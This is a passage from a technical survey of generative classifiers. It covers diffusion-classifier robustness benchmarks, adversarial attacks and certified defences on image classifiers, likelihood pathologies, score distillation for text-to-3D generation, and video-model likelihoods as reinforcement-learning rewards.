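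CCA addresses the same weakness that Fetaya and colleagues found in normalizing flows, where the label has little effect on the likelihood. This weakness grows with size in VARs. The largest model generated better images than the smallest, but was less accurate on ImageNet photographs (65.0%, compared with 83.3%). Chen and colleagues found that larger VARs predict the finer grids well even when given the wrong label. But RandAR, another autoregressive model, became more accurate as it grew.

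### Snow and cartoons

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy falls as a change to an image gradually becomes stronger. Its images were made with Stable Diffusion 2, using small add-ons to the model's weights to control the strength of each change. Increasing the strength of the snow add-on, for example, takes a scene from light snowfall to heavy snow while keeping its layout much the same. Automatic filters removed most pictures that no longer showed the right object.

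The full benchmark has 14 such changes, but the diffusion classifier is so slow that Dünkel and colleagues tested it on only two, snow and cartoon style, with about 12,000 images. The classifier's accuracy dropped by an average of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 7 for a supervised vision transformer and 5 for a *masked autoencoder*. It fell further behind as the changes became stronger.

A masked autoencoder first learns to fill in hidden parts of images and then learns to label them. It did well, but on the full benchmark, two networks that had learned from unlabelled images without reconstructing them were more robust, so its result doesn't clearly favour learning by reconstruction.

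The synthetic images may have put the diffusion classifier at a disadvantage. Jeong and colleagues found that diffusion classifiers are good at recognising images generated by their own model but much worse with those from a different diffusion model. Measuring the drop in accuracy from unaltered synthetic images corrects for some of this disadvantage, but perhaps not all. The cartoon result also agrees with Chen and colleagues' test on real images, where the diffusion classifier had no advantage on renditions.

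### Matching attributes to objects

Scenes with two objects test whether a classifier matches each attribute to the right object. In a picture of a strawberry and a banana, a model that only detects which colours and fruits are present might accept "a yellow strawberry". *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* measured such mistakes for OpenCLIP and a diffusion classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2. Each pair of figures in the table gives OpenCLIP's percentage first and the diffusion classifier's second. "Swapped" means that the model chose the other object's attribute.

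| Attribute | One object, correct | Two objects, correct | Two objects, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colour | 95.8 / 77.6 | 11.2 / 21.2 | 86.7 / 64.0 |
| Unnatural colour | 100 / 100 | 61.9 / 61.5 | 36.1 / 33.9 |
| Characteristic part | 35.6 / 35.6 | 9.5 / 11.2 | 60.2 / 16.0 |
| Material or texture | 64.4 / 36.6 | 25.9 / 7.9 | 44.5 / 15.6 |
| Shape | 98.0 / 81.2 | 38.2 / 55.4 | 61.9 / 44.6 |
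| Size | 82.0 / 62.0 | 33.8 / 53.3 | 66.2 / 46.7 |
| Temperature | 77.0 / 81.0 | 25.8 / 48.7 | 74.2 / 51.3 |

The diffusion classifier was usually worse than OpenCLIP with one object, but it swapped attributes less often in every category, though this isn't always evidence that it represented the scene better. For shape, size and temperature, nearly every answer was either correct or swapped, so guessing would score about 50%. The diffusion classifier scored close to that, and OpenCLIP scored well below it because it systematically gave the wrong object's attribute. For material and texture, the diffusion classifier made fewer swaps mainly because most of its answers fitted neither object, and OpenCLIP was right more than three times as often.

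The same study also measured how much large objects and backgrounds affect the two models. The diffusion classifier rejected 95% of descriptions that misnamed the largest object in a scene, but only 59% of those that misnamed a smaller object. OpenCLIP rejected nearly 100% and 77%, respectively. Giving photographs a background with a clashing texture lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91% to 72%, but OpenCLIP's only from 98% to 90%. Heavy snow also changes much of the background, which might be one reason the diffusion classifier did poorly on CNS-Bench, though neither study tested this.

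## Adversarial attacks on diffusion classifiers and on adversarially trained classifiers

The earlier tests used sketches, artworks and photographs, but no adversarial examples. ABS resisted attacks on handwritten digits but could not handle photographs. Because diffusion classifiers can handle photographs, researchers have tested whether they also resist attacks, and have compared them with discriminative networks trained specifically for that purpose.

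### Why noise might protect a classifier

Most of these tests use CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. If a diffusion classifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the noise is about eight times the attacker's largest allowed change. The classifier also averages its errors over many noise levels, so an attack that works at only one of them may not change the label.

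Noise hides a coordinated change less well. Shifting all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 change of 1.74. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, a network sensitive to that exact pattern could combine the shifts into a signal about seven standard deviations in size. An L2 change of 0.5 would give a signal of only two. Noise should therefore protect better against small L2 changes than against the usual L-infinity ones.

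### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, attacked a diffusion classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 images, assuming the attacker knows the whole model. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, for L-infinity and L2 changes, and StAdv, which moves pixels slightly instead of recolouring them.

The plain diffusion classifier kept 77% accuracy under L2 changes of up to 0.5, but only 36% under the L-infinity limit. On the altered images, its denoising errors were much larger than those of an ideal diffusion model. Chen, Dong and colleagues therefore added a cleaning step before classification. This step makes five small adjustments to the image to reduce the diffusion model's error when given no label, and no colour value may change by more than 8/255. They call the combination the Robust Diffusion Classifier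 (RDC).

| | Unaltered | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
| Joint energy-based model (JEM) | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| Zimmermann's denoising classifier | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
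| Cleaning step, then a discriminative network | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| RDC | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

RDC leads the adversarially trained networks by nearly five points under L-infinity attacks, but that lead is uncertain because each score is based on only 512 images and has a margin of error of about four points. RDC has a clearer advantage in the range of attacks it resists. Each adversarially trained network does best against the kind of change it trained on, and both fail almost completely under StAdv.

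The generative objective explains only part of RDC's score. An ordinary discriminative network reaches 71.7% under L-infinity attacks when the cleaning step is applied first, twice the score of the plain diffusion classifier. Two other generative classifiers in the table have almost no resistance to attack, although one of them was also trained to remove noise.

The StAdv column also needs caution, because the plain diffusion classifier is exactly as accurate under this attack as on unaltered images. The classifier may be immune, or the attack may not be working properly.

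Chen, Dong and colleagues also calculated how an ideal diffusion model would classify these images, and found that it would resist every attack. But they defined the ideal model as the one with the lowest possible error on the training and test images combined. This model has memorised the test images and their labels, and an altered test image is still very close to its original. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a model that hasn't seen the test images could come near 100% accuracy under attack.

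### What a certificate guarantees

A *certificate* is a proof that no change to an image within a given distance can alter its label, as *DiffSmooth* (2023) explains. Failed attacks can't prove this, because a better attack might succeed. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) produced certificates with *randomized smoothing*, in which the classifier labels thousands of noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common label.

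The proof relies on the overlap between sets of noisy copies. If two images differ only slightly, adding heavy noise to each produces nearly the same range of copies, so a label that wins easily for one image must also win for the other. The guaranteed L2 radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share of the copies, and p_B is a cautious estimate of the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. With σ = 0.25, shares of 84% and 16% guarantee a radius of 0.25, and shares of 97.7% and 2.3% guarantee a radius of 0.5. More noise increases the radius for the same shares but also makes the copies harder to label.

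Classifiers trained on clean images do badly on noisy copies. Many earlier methods, including DensePure, used a diffusion model to denoise each copy before passing it to a discriminative network. Chen, Dong and colleagues instead extended the diffusion classifier to estimate the label of a noisy image directly. The table shows the share of 512 CIFAR-10 images that each method labels correctly with a guarantee at the given radius.

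| L2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The guarantee holds only with high probability, because it depends on shares estimated from 10,000 copies. Computing it takes about a billion runs of the network per image. It also covers much less than the usual L-infinity attack, which can shift every colour value by up to 8/255. A radius of 0.5 allows a shift of only about 2/255 in every value.

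Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including a discriminative one. The proof of robustness comes from the vote over noisy copies of the input, and the generative model improves accuracy on those copies.

Chen, Dong and colleagues also proved that the plain diffusion classifier's probabilities change only gradually as the input changes, even without a vote. This guarantees an average radius of 0.156, and the method of proof cannot guarantee more than 0.39. Yet the plain classifier kept 77% accuracy against attacks that could change the input by up to 0.5. The proof may be too cautious, or the attacks may have been too weak, or both.

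### How a weak attack flatters a defence

A defence can seem strong just because its gradient is hard to use, which researchers call *gradient masking*. This may have happened with ABS. Random noise can cause it, because a change that would fool the model under one draw of the noise may fail under the next. Attackers can average the gradient over many draws, but each draw adds computation. Computing an exact gradient through a long chain of denoising steps also takes so much memory that testers have often used approximations.

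The best-documented example is *diffusion purification*, which adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary discriminative classifier. One version, DiffPure, had a first reported accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under the usual L-infinity limit. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) describes later tests that lowered that figure to about 46%, and then to 16.8% when the attacker could control for the random noise.

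In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in the code earlier studies had used to compute gradients. Correcting them lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 62% to 48% under the same evaluation rule. They then purified each image ten times. Accuracy was 17% if a single wrong label counted as a failure, and 39% if the majority label decided. The fall from 70% to 17% therefore reflects both better attacks and a stricter definition of failure. The accuracy of MimicDiffusion, another purification method, fell from a reported 93% to 26% even with a majority vote.

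Purification provides some real protection. When Liu and Wei held the noise fixed and purified many slightly different versions of the same image, the versions ended up about four times closer together, which makes it harder for an attacker to push one across a class boundary. But purification didn't bring attacked images back to the originals, although its inventors had supposed it did. In one test, it increased their average L2 distance from the originals from 1.1 to 3.6.

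These results don't apply directly to RDC, which uses its diffusion model to classify inputs as well as to clean them. Chen, Dong and colleagues also found that RDC's gradients vary little between runs, with an average similarity of about 98%. They estimated that DiffPure was more than 640 times as random.

The cleaning step is harder to evaluate because an exact gradient through all five adjustments needed too much memory. Chen, Dong and colleagues instead attacked RDC as if cleaning left the image unchanged. They could check this shortcut only on a version with one adjustment, where accuracy under attack was 69.5% with exact gradients and 69.9% with the shortcut. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the shortcut works well against filters that barely alter an image but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which alter it substantially. RDC's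 cleaning step changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, so the shortcut may be adequate for RDC.

Nobody seems to have independently tested the full version with exact gradients. A different diffusion classifier, based on Stable Diffusion, also resisted AutoAttack in *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024). But *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies which found that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defences, so RDC's 75.7% could drop under a stronger attack.

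### Training on the worst nearby image

Adversarial training takes a more direct approach. Ordinary training minimises a network's average loss on its training images, while adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image near each one:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

Here f_θ is the network, L is its classification loss and δ is the change to the image. For each training image, an attack searches for a δ that maximizes the loss, and the network then learns to give the altered image its original label. With the usual ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as normal. The objective is still discriminative because the network learns only to predict labels.

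Adversarial training changes which features are useful to a network. Suppose that cat photographs contain a faint pattern that raises some colour values by 0.01 and lowers others by the same amount, while dog photographs contain the reverse. Across thousands of values, the pattern could identify the animal reliably, so ordinary training would favour using it. But an attacker who can change each value by 0.031 can turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern, so a network that relied on it would make constant errors under adversarial training. If the outline of an ear differs from its background by 0.4, the network can still use that outline, because the attacker can reduce the contrast only to about 0.34, even by changing both the outline and the background.

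The gradient of a class score shows how to change each pixel to raise that score. In an ordinary network, the gradient often looks like noise because imperceptible patterns are enough to raise the score. If a network responds mainly to features large enough to survive an attack, raising the score means adding such features to the image, where people can see them.

### Pictures from a classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used these gradients to generate images with a ResNet-50 they had trained adversarially on ImageNet. They started from a random blur with roughly the colours and layout of the target class, then changed its pixels to raise the score for that class while keeping the image within a set distance of the original blur. The images were varied and recognisable, although the network labelled only 45% of ImageNet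 photographs correctly.

Santurkar and colleagues compared their classifier's pictures with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on two automatic measures. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently and the set covers many classes. The classifier's pictures scored 259 and BigGAN's 233. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The classifier's pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so the Inception Score probably overstates their quality.

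The same method filled in missing parts of photographs, turned sketches into realistic images and gave horses the stripes of zebras. In one failure, it altered the background instead of the animal when used with a network trained to distinguish horses from zebras and to resist L-infinity changes. A small attack cannot remove a feature as large as grass or savannah, so adversarial training does not penalize a network for relying on it. A network can therefore resist small changes and still rely on a spurious feature.

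Using an adversarially trained classifier to search for pictures resembles sampling from a JEM, and both kinds of training repeatedly search for images that expose an error and then correct it. But JEM training corrects the probabilities of images anywhere in image space, whereas adversarial training corrects only the labels of images near real photographs. Like ordinary classifier training, adversarial training never trains the network to estimate how probable an image is. Despite the resemblance, the JEM is not robust, with an accuracy of 8.2% under L-infinity attack.

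### How far adversarial training has come

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, tracks the progress of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Under the 8/255 limit, Madry's original method classifies 44.0% of attacked images correctly. The leading entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), classifies 73.7% of them correctly, and 93.7% of unaltered images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. A later entry appeared to beat it with 75.3%, but a better attack lowered that figure to 73.1%.

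The leading network scores two points lower than RDC, but its score comes from all 10,000 test images and more thoroughly tested attacks. RDC isn't on the leaderboard. RobustBench's rules, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, exclude defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop, and RDC uses both. According to the rules, such defences often make attacks harder to carry out without making the classifier much more robust.

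Generative models have contributed to this progress by supplying training data. The leading network learned from 300 million synthetic images as well as real ones. Generative models' features can also help. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) further improved adversarial training by bringing the classifier's internal features closer to those of a diffusion model. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small discriminative classifiers on a diffusion model's features and reports good robustness without adversarial training.

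Scale alone will probably not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% accuracy. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the advanced chips available in 2024.

### When the altered image fools people too

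Bartoldson and colleagues investigated the missing 10% by examining the 2,629 altered images that fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each one. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on these images and about 89% on the unaltered versions. If they would also have recognised every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%.

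The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted the image. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the image now clearly showed another animal or vehicle. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

This comparison favours people because the attacks searched for changes that would fool the network. Nobody can run the same search on a human brain, so 90.5% doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them. The three raters also belonged to the team that built the network, though the team released a public quiz so others could repeat the test.

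Even so, the invalid images are evidence that the network relies partly on features that people use, because some of the changes that fool it turn a horse into something people no longer call a horse. Attacks on ABS similarly often produced images between two digits, but ABS acquired this property through a generative objective, while this network acquired it through a discriminative one.

### Beyond the permitted change

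Under the usual limits, the best results for the two objectives are close, though the diffusion classifier's score is somewhat uncertain. Both results depend on keeping the search near a real photograph. Kassis and colleagues removed the limit on individual colour values and instead required the altered image to look similar to the original, according to a learned measure of visual similarity. They also made the changes smooth across neighbouring pixels, so that random noise hid them less well.

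On CIFAR-10, diffusion purification kept at most 3.1% accuracy under this attack, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. An adversarially trained network kept 0.8%. *TARO* (2026) reported 0.0% accuracy for two standard purification methods, though its own defence kept substantially more. None of these tests included RDC.

Certificates also cover only a small region. Raising every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 changes the picture very little for a person, but the change has an L2 length of 5.5, and the largest radius in the certificate table is 1.0. A search that starts from noise, or runs until the score stops rising, can end much further than 1.0 from any real photograph.

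## Creating images by maximising a generative model's score

When a search builds an image from scratch, the result depends on which score it maximises. A generative classifier computes a likelihood p(x|y) for every label, but it chooses between labels by the ratio of those likelihoods. Far from real data, one can rise while the other falls.

### Why the ratio never pulls a search back

Suppose that inputs have a single feature x. Class A follows a bell curve centred on +1 and class B one centred on −1, both with variance s². Leaving out a constant that they share, the log-likelihoods are −(x − 1)²/2s² for A and −(x + 1)²/2s² for B. Subtracting the second from the first gives

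$$\log\frac{p(x|A)}{p(x|B)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2x}{s^2}$$

With s = 0.5, this is 8x. At x = 1, the centre of class A, the classifier gives A a probability of 99.97%. At x = 10, which is 18 standard deviations from that centre, it gives A an even higher probability, although the density of A is e¹⁶² times lower there than at x = 1. Logistic regression trained on the same data would also learn a score of about 8x, so the generative classifier has no advantage over a discriminative one here. If the classes had different variances, the classifier would choose the wider class far from the data in every direction.

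Only the likelihood falls as x moves away from the data, so a search has to use the likelihood as its stopping signal. The constant η in the digit classifier ABS makes its probabilities depend on the size of the likelihoods as well as their ratio. That may be why a search starting from noise could not make ABS confident about an unrecognisable image.

### The most probable image is not a typical one

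In the one-feature example, maximising the likelihood of class A gives x = 1, a typical member of the class. With many features, the maximum can be very unlike a typical member. Suppose that an image has 3,072 colour values, as in CIFAR-10, and that each independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 (medium grey) and standard deviation 1. The probability density is highest when every value is 0, which gives a blank grey square. But the squared distance of a random sample from that point averages 3,072, so nearly all samples lie about 55 away from it. The blank square is about e¹⁵³⁶ times as dense as a typical sample, but the region around it is so small that samples almost never land there.

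Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give a simpler example. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but so many sequences have close to 600 heads that people see only those.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, modified a diffusion model's sampler to see what the densest images look like in real models. An ordinary random sampler removes some noise at each step and adds a little fresh noise. Theirs does the same until it reaches a chosen noise level, then stops adding fresh noise. This finds the densest result exactly only for bell-curve data, but it worked well as an approximation. On CIFAR-10, at every noise level they chose, the image it found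 had a higher likelihood than any of 512 ordinary samples.

With models trained on faces, churches and ImageNet, the sampler produced blank images if it stopped adding noise early, cartoon-like drawings if it stopped midway and blurry pictures if it stopped late. The training data contained no cartoons. When Karczewski and colleagues blurred real photographs of faces, the likelihood always rose, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 sharp and blurred images, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was −0.97, meaning that images with smaller files tended to have higher likelihoods. Six in seven of those images were blurred, so the correlation may be weaker for sharp photographs alone.

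This bias toward simple images need not harm a classifier, which compares the same image under different labels, because the image's simplicity raises all the likelihoods by similar amounts. A search for high-scoring images can change the image itself, and removing detail is an easy way to raise the score.

### Unfamiliar images can have higher likelihoods

One possible safeguard is to maximise the ratio but reject any image whose likelihood falls below a minimum. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found a serious problem with this. They trained normalizing flows on one set of images and measured the likelihood the flows assigned to another. The table gives the average number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

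| Training images | Test images | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant images | 0.59 |
| Clothing | Clothing, new images | 2.96 |
| Clothing | MNIST digits | 1.83 |

A flow trained only on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs, by about 3,300 bits per image. Variational autoencoders and an autoregressive model behaved the same way, and averaging the likelihoods of five flows barely changed the result. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than photographs of house numbers.

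Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the variation in pixel values. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. In the bell-curve example, images whose values had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1 would sit closer to the dense centre, and their log-likelihood would be higher by 0.375 per value, or 1,152 in total. The researchers derived their explanation for a restricted kind of flow and with an approximation, but its prediction that moving all colours towards grey would raise the likelihood held for both datasets.

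A minimum likelihood would therefore accept house numbers and blank squares. Also rejecting images with unusually high likelihood would catch these, but a search could get around that rule too. Under any model, random noise takes at least 8 bits per value on average to encode, far more than a photograph, while a blank image takes far fewer. A blank image with the right amount of faint noise will therefore have the same likelihood as a photograph, so likelihood alone can't guarantee that an image resembles the training data.

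### Building a 3D object from a caption

Despite these problems, generative models have proved useful for creating things by search. Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, used Imagen to make three-dimensional objects from captions, although Imagen had learned only from flat pictures. They represented each object as a *neural radiance field* (NeRF), a small network that stores the colour and opacity of every point in space. A renderer can turn it into a picture from any angle. The NeRF starts out random, and the system then repeats these steps 15,000 times, which takes about an hour and a half:

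1. Choose a random camera position and light, and render a picture of 64 × 64 pixels.
2. Add noise to the picture.
3. Let Imagen predict the noise from the noisy picture and the caption, adding words such as "back view" to match the camera.
4. Subtract the noise that was really added from Imagen's prediction.
5. Use the difference to adjust the NeRF.

If Imagen predicts more noise than step 2 added, the excess comes from something in the rendering that does not fit the caption or does not look like a real picture. The adjustment reduces it. In symbols, the gradient is

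$$\nabla_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w_t\,(\hat\epsilon(x_t,y,t)-\epsilon)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

where θ is the NeRF's parameters, x is the rendering, ε is the added noise and ε̂ is Imagen's prediction. The last factor converts a change in the pixels into a change in the NeRF. Poole and colleagues call this method *score distillation sampling* (SDS).

They had first tried to minimise the denoising error itself, which a diffusion classifier uses in place of the likelihood. This failed to produce realistic images even when they optimised a 2D image directly. The full gradient of the error includes the derivative of Imagen's network, which takes a lot of computation and is poorly conditioned at low noise levels. They left that factor out to get the update above, which moves the rendering towards images that are more probable once noise has been added. So a score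 that works for choosing between labels can be a poor target for optimising an image, even when the same model can provide a useful direction for changing it.

### Comparison with maximising a CLIP score

An earlier method, Dream Fields, also optimised a NeRF, but maximised CLIP's score for how well each rendering matched the caption. Poole and colleagues rebuilt Dream Fields with their own 3D representation and compared the two methods on 153 captions. The table shows how often CLIP could pick out the right caption from a rendering. The Dream Fields search had used the B/16 version of CLIP but not B/32. For the last column, the researchers removed all colour from the objects, leaving only their shape.

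| | Colour, judged by B/16 | Colour, judged by B/32 | Shape only, judged by B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 79.1% | 77.1% | – |
| Dream Fields, rebuilt | 99.9% | 78.6% | 1.3% |
| DreamFusion | 77.5% | 75.1% | 42.5% |

The objects from Dream Fields scored far above real photographs on the version of CLIP that had guided the search. They also scored slightly above photographs on the other version of CLIP, so checking the result with a similar network would not have exposed the problem. The problem was visible in the objects' shapes, which were hardly recognisable without colour. DreamFusion's objects did not have such inflated scores, and their shapes were much better.

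Imagen's guidance was only part of the reason. Poole and colleagues also varied the lighting, sometimes rendered the object without colour during the search, and matched the caption to the camera angle. Each change improved the shapes. A basic version without them scored highest on plain colour pictures, but its bulldog had several heads. The SDS update could therefore also reward an image painted on a poor shape, and the researchers had to add these changes by hand to prevent that.

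### The classifier hidden in the update

SDS appears to maximise a likelihood, but in practice most of its guidance comes from a ratio. Imagen can predict noise with or without a caption, and DreamFusion exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,y,t) + \omega\left[\epsilon(x_t,y,t)-\epsilon(x_t,t)\right]$$

The weight ω is 100, far higher than image generators normally use. The part in brackets points along the gradient of log p(x_t|y) − log p(x_t). By Bayes' rule, this is also the gradient of log p(y|x_t), where p(y|x_t) is the output of a classifier that nobody trained separately.

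Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested the two parts of the update separately in *Text-to-3D with Classifier Score Distillation*. The search failed when they used only the likelihood part, by setting ω to 0. Using only the classifier part produced detailed objects that they judged better than those from standard SDS.

It is surprising that maximising a ratio works so well in DreamFusion. In the one-feature example, adding noise with variance t² changes the log-ratio to 2x/(s² + t²), which still increases without limit as x grows. Noise may help by hiding the faint patterns that fool ordinary classifiers, much as it helps diffusion classifiers resist small adversarial changes. The renderer's limits also keep the search from reaching most meaningless images. DreamFusion's advantage over CLIP can't come simply from replacing a ratio with a likelihood. It may come from the generative model having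 learned a better classifier as a by-product.

Some of the remaining faults resemble those in the toy examples. Poole and colleagues report that SDS often gives colours that are too strong and surfaces that are too smooth. A ratio that kept rising would push colour values towards the limits of their fixed range, and a search for dense images would remove detail. The researchers link the smoothness to the search for dense points, since the smoothness was worse at low values of ω, but they don't trace the strong colours to the ratio.

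### Matching a distribution instead of climbing to its peak

SDS objects also vary little between runs. Ramanan and Rajagopalan (2026), in *Probability-Flow Distillation*, show why by following many images through the search at once. Each image moves towards a nearby peak of the density, regardless of where the others are. If the target is a bell curve, all the images converge on its centre, and their spread shrinks exponentially.

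One remedy is *variational score distillation* (VSD). According to *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (2026), a system called ProlificDreamer introduced it to make objects more varied and less smooth. VSD trains a second diffusion model on the current renderings and moves each image in the direction

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) - \nabla \log q_t(x_t)$$

where p_t is the density of real images with noise added and q_t is the density of the renderings with noise added. If the renderings crowd around one peak, q_t is high there and the second term pushes them apart. Once the two densities match, the update is zero.

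Ramanan and Rajagopalan compared SDS and VSD with their own method, *probability-flow distillation* (PFD), which is also meant to match the two densities but replaces the random noise with a fixed path. They generated 10,000 faces with each method and scored them by FID (lower is better). They also made 3D objects from 22 captions and scored them with ImageReward, a network trained to predict human preferences.

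| | FID, faces | ImageReward, 3D objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 24.4 to 25.5 | – |
| SDS | 236.8 | −1.15 |
| VSD | 16.6 | 0.68 |
| PFD | 16.9 | 0.89 |

The faces SDS generated were nearly identical, which largely explains its very poor FID. VSD and PFD even beat ordinary sampling from the same diffusion model. The 3D comparison is weaker evidence because it covers few captions and relies on another learned score.

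### Objects with several faces

A 3D dog with a face on every side is a harder error to prevent. Researchers call this the *Janus problem*, after the Roman god with two faces. This can happen because each rendering can look like a good photograph of a dog, and the diffusion model never receives two sides of the object together.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, traced the problem to the training photographs. They ran an automatic classifier on 10,000 images sampled from LAION-2B, a collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and found many more front views than side or back views. When the camera is behind the object, the diffusion model may still restore the noisy picture as a front view, so the update adds a face on the back. Choosing camera positions evenly doesn't help with this.

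Zhang and colleagues generated 20 pictures of the object from behind and selected the three that best matched the words "back view". During the search, they pushed the diffusion model's internal features towards those of the selected pictures. The share of DreamFusion's objects with extra or misplaced faces, judged by eye, fell from 72.7% to 63.6%. In two newer systems, it fell from 68.2% to 56.4% and from 58.1% to 48.4%. Many of the remaining faults appeared between the front and the side, where the method gives little guidance.

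Other remedies change the diffusion model or the way the search uses it. MVDream trains the model further on several views of the same object. This improves consistency, but Zhang and colleagues say it weakens textures and works less well on unfamiliar kinds of object. *Stratified Multi-View Aggregation for Score Distillation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and averages the update over several camera angles at each step.

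*Preference Score Distillation* (2026) adds a learned reward for what people like. The reward improves the objects' appearance, but some still have several faces, and the paper warns that the search could exploit errors in the reward. *CoRe* (2026) documents such a failure in video generation. It trained a reward model on pairs of better and worse videos, froze it, and trained a generator to raise the reward model's score. The videos began to blur after about 15 steps and had collapsed by step 100.

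Continuing to train the generator on its ordinary task slowed the damage but did not prevent it. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of motion fell from 68.1 to 27.8 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. Halfway through, generated videos received a reward of 0.753, while real ones received 0.554. A reward higher than that of real examples was therefore a warning sign, as it was with Dream Fields.

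### A video model's likelihood as an agent's reward

A generative model can also score behaviour. Escontrela and colleagues trained video models on recordings of experts, such as a simulated robot opening a drawer or a program playing Pong. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring more reward. The reward, called VIPER, was the log-probability that the video model assigned to the next frame given the preceding ones, so the agent received more reward when its behaviour looked like an expert's.

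Maximising that probability alone would favour the most probable behaviour over typical behaviour, like the 1,000 heads. Escontrela and colleagues instead aimed to match the distribution of the agent's videos, q, to the video model's distribution, p:

$$D_{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = \mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(x)] - H[q]$$

H[q] is the entropy of q, which is higher when the agent's videos are more varied. Minimising the expression therefore raises the likelihood while keeping behaviour varied. VSD follows from the same principle. VIPER replaces the exact entropy with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. The agent's behaviour collapsed when the researchers removed this bonus.

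Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 tasks in three sets of simulated environments. On 15 control tasks, it came close to an expert trained with the true reward. It also did better than a discriminative alternative, in which a network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's and the agent learns to fool it. They note that such networks often rely on spurious features. The discriminative reward did much worse when one network had to cover many tasks, whereas VIPER used a single video model for each set of environments.

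The likelihood also had weaknesses. In the robot-arm tasks, consecutive frames of the expert videos were almost identical, so the model gave high likelihoods to an arm that stayed still, and the agents rarely moved. Using only every fourth frame solved this. In Pong, the experts' opponents never scored, and agents played erratically once their own opponent scored. Masking the scoreboard made them more stable. The scoreboard affected the likelihood much as the sand did in the cow example.

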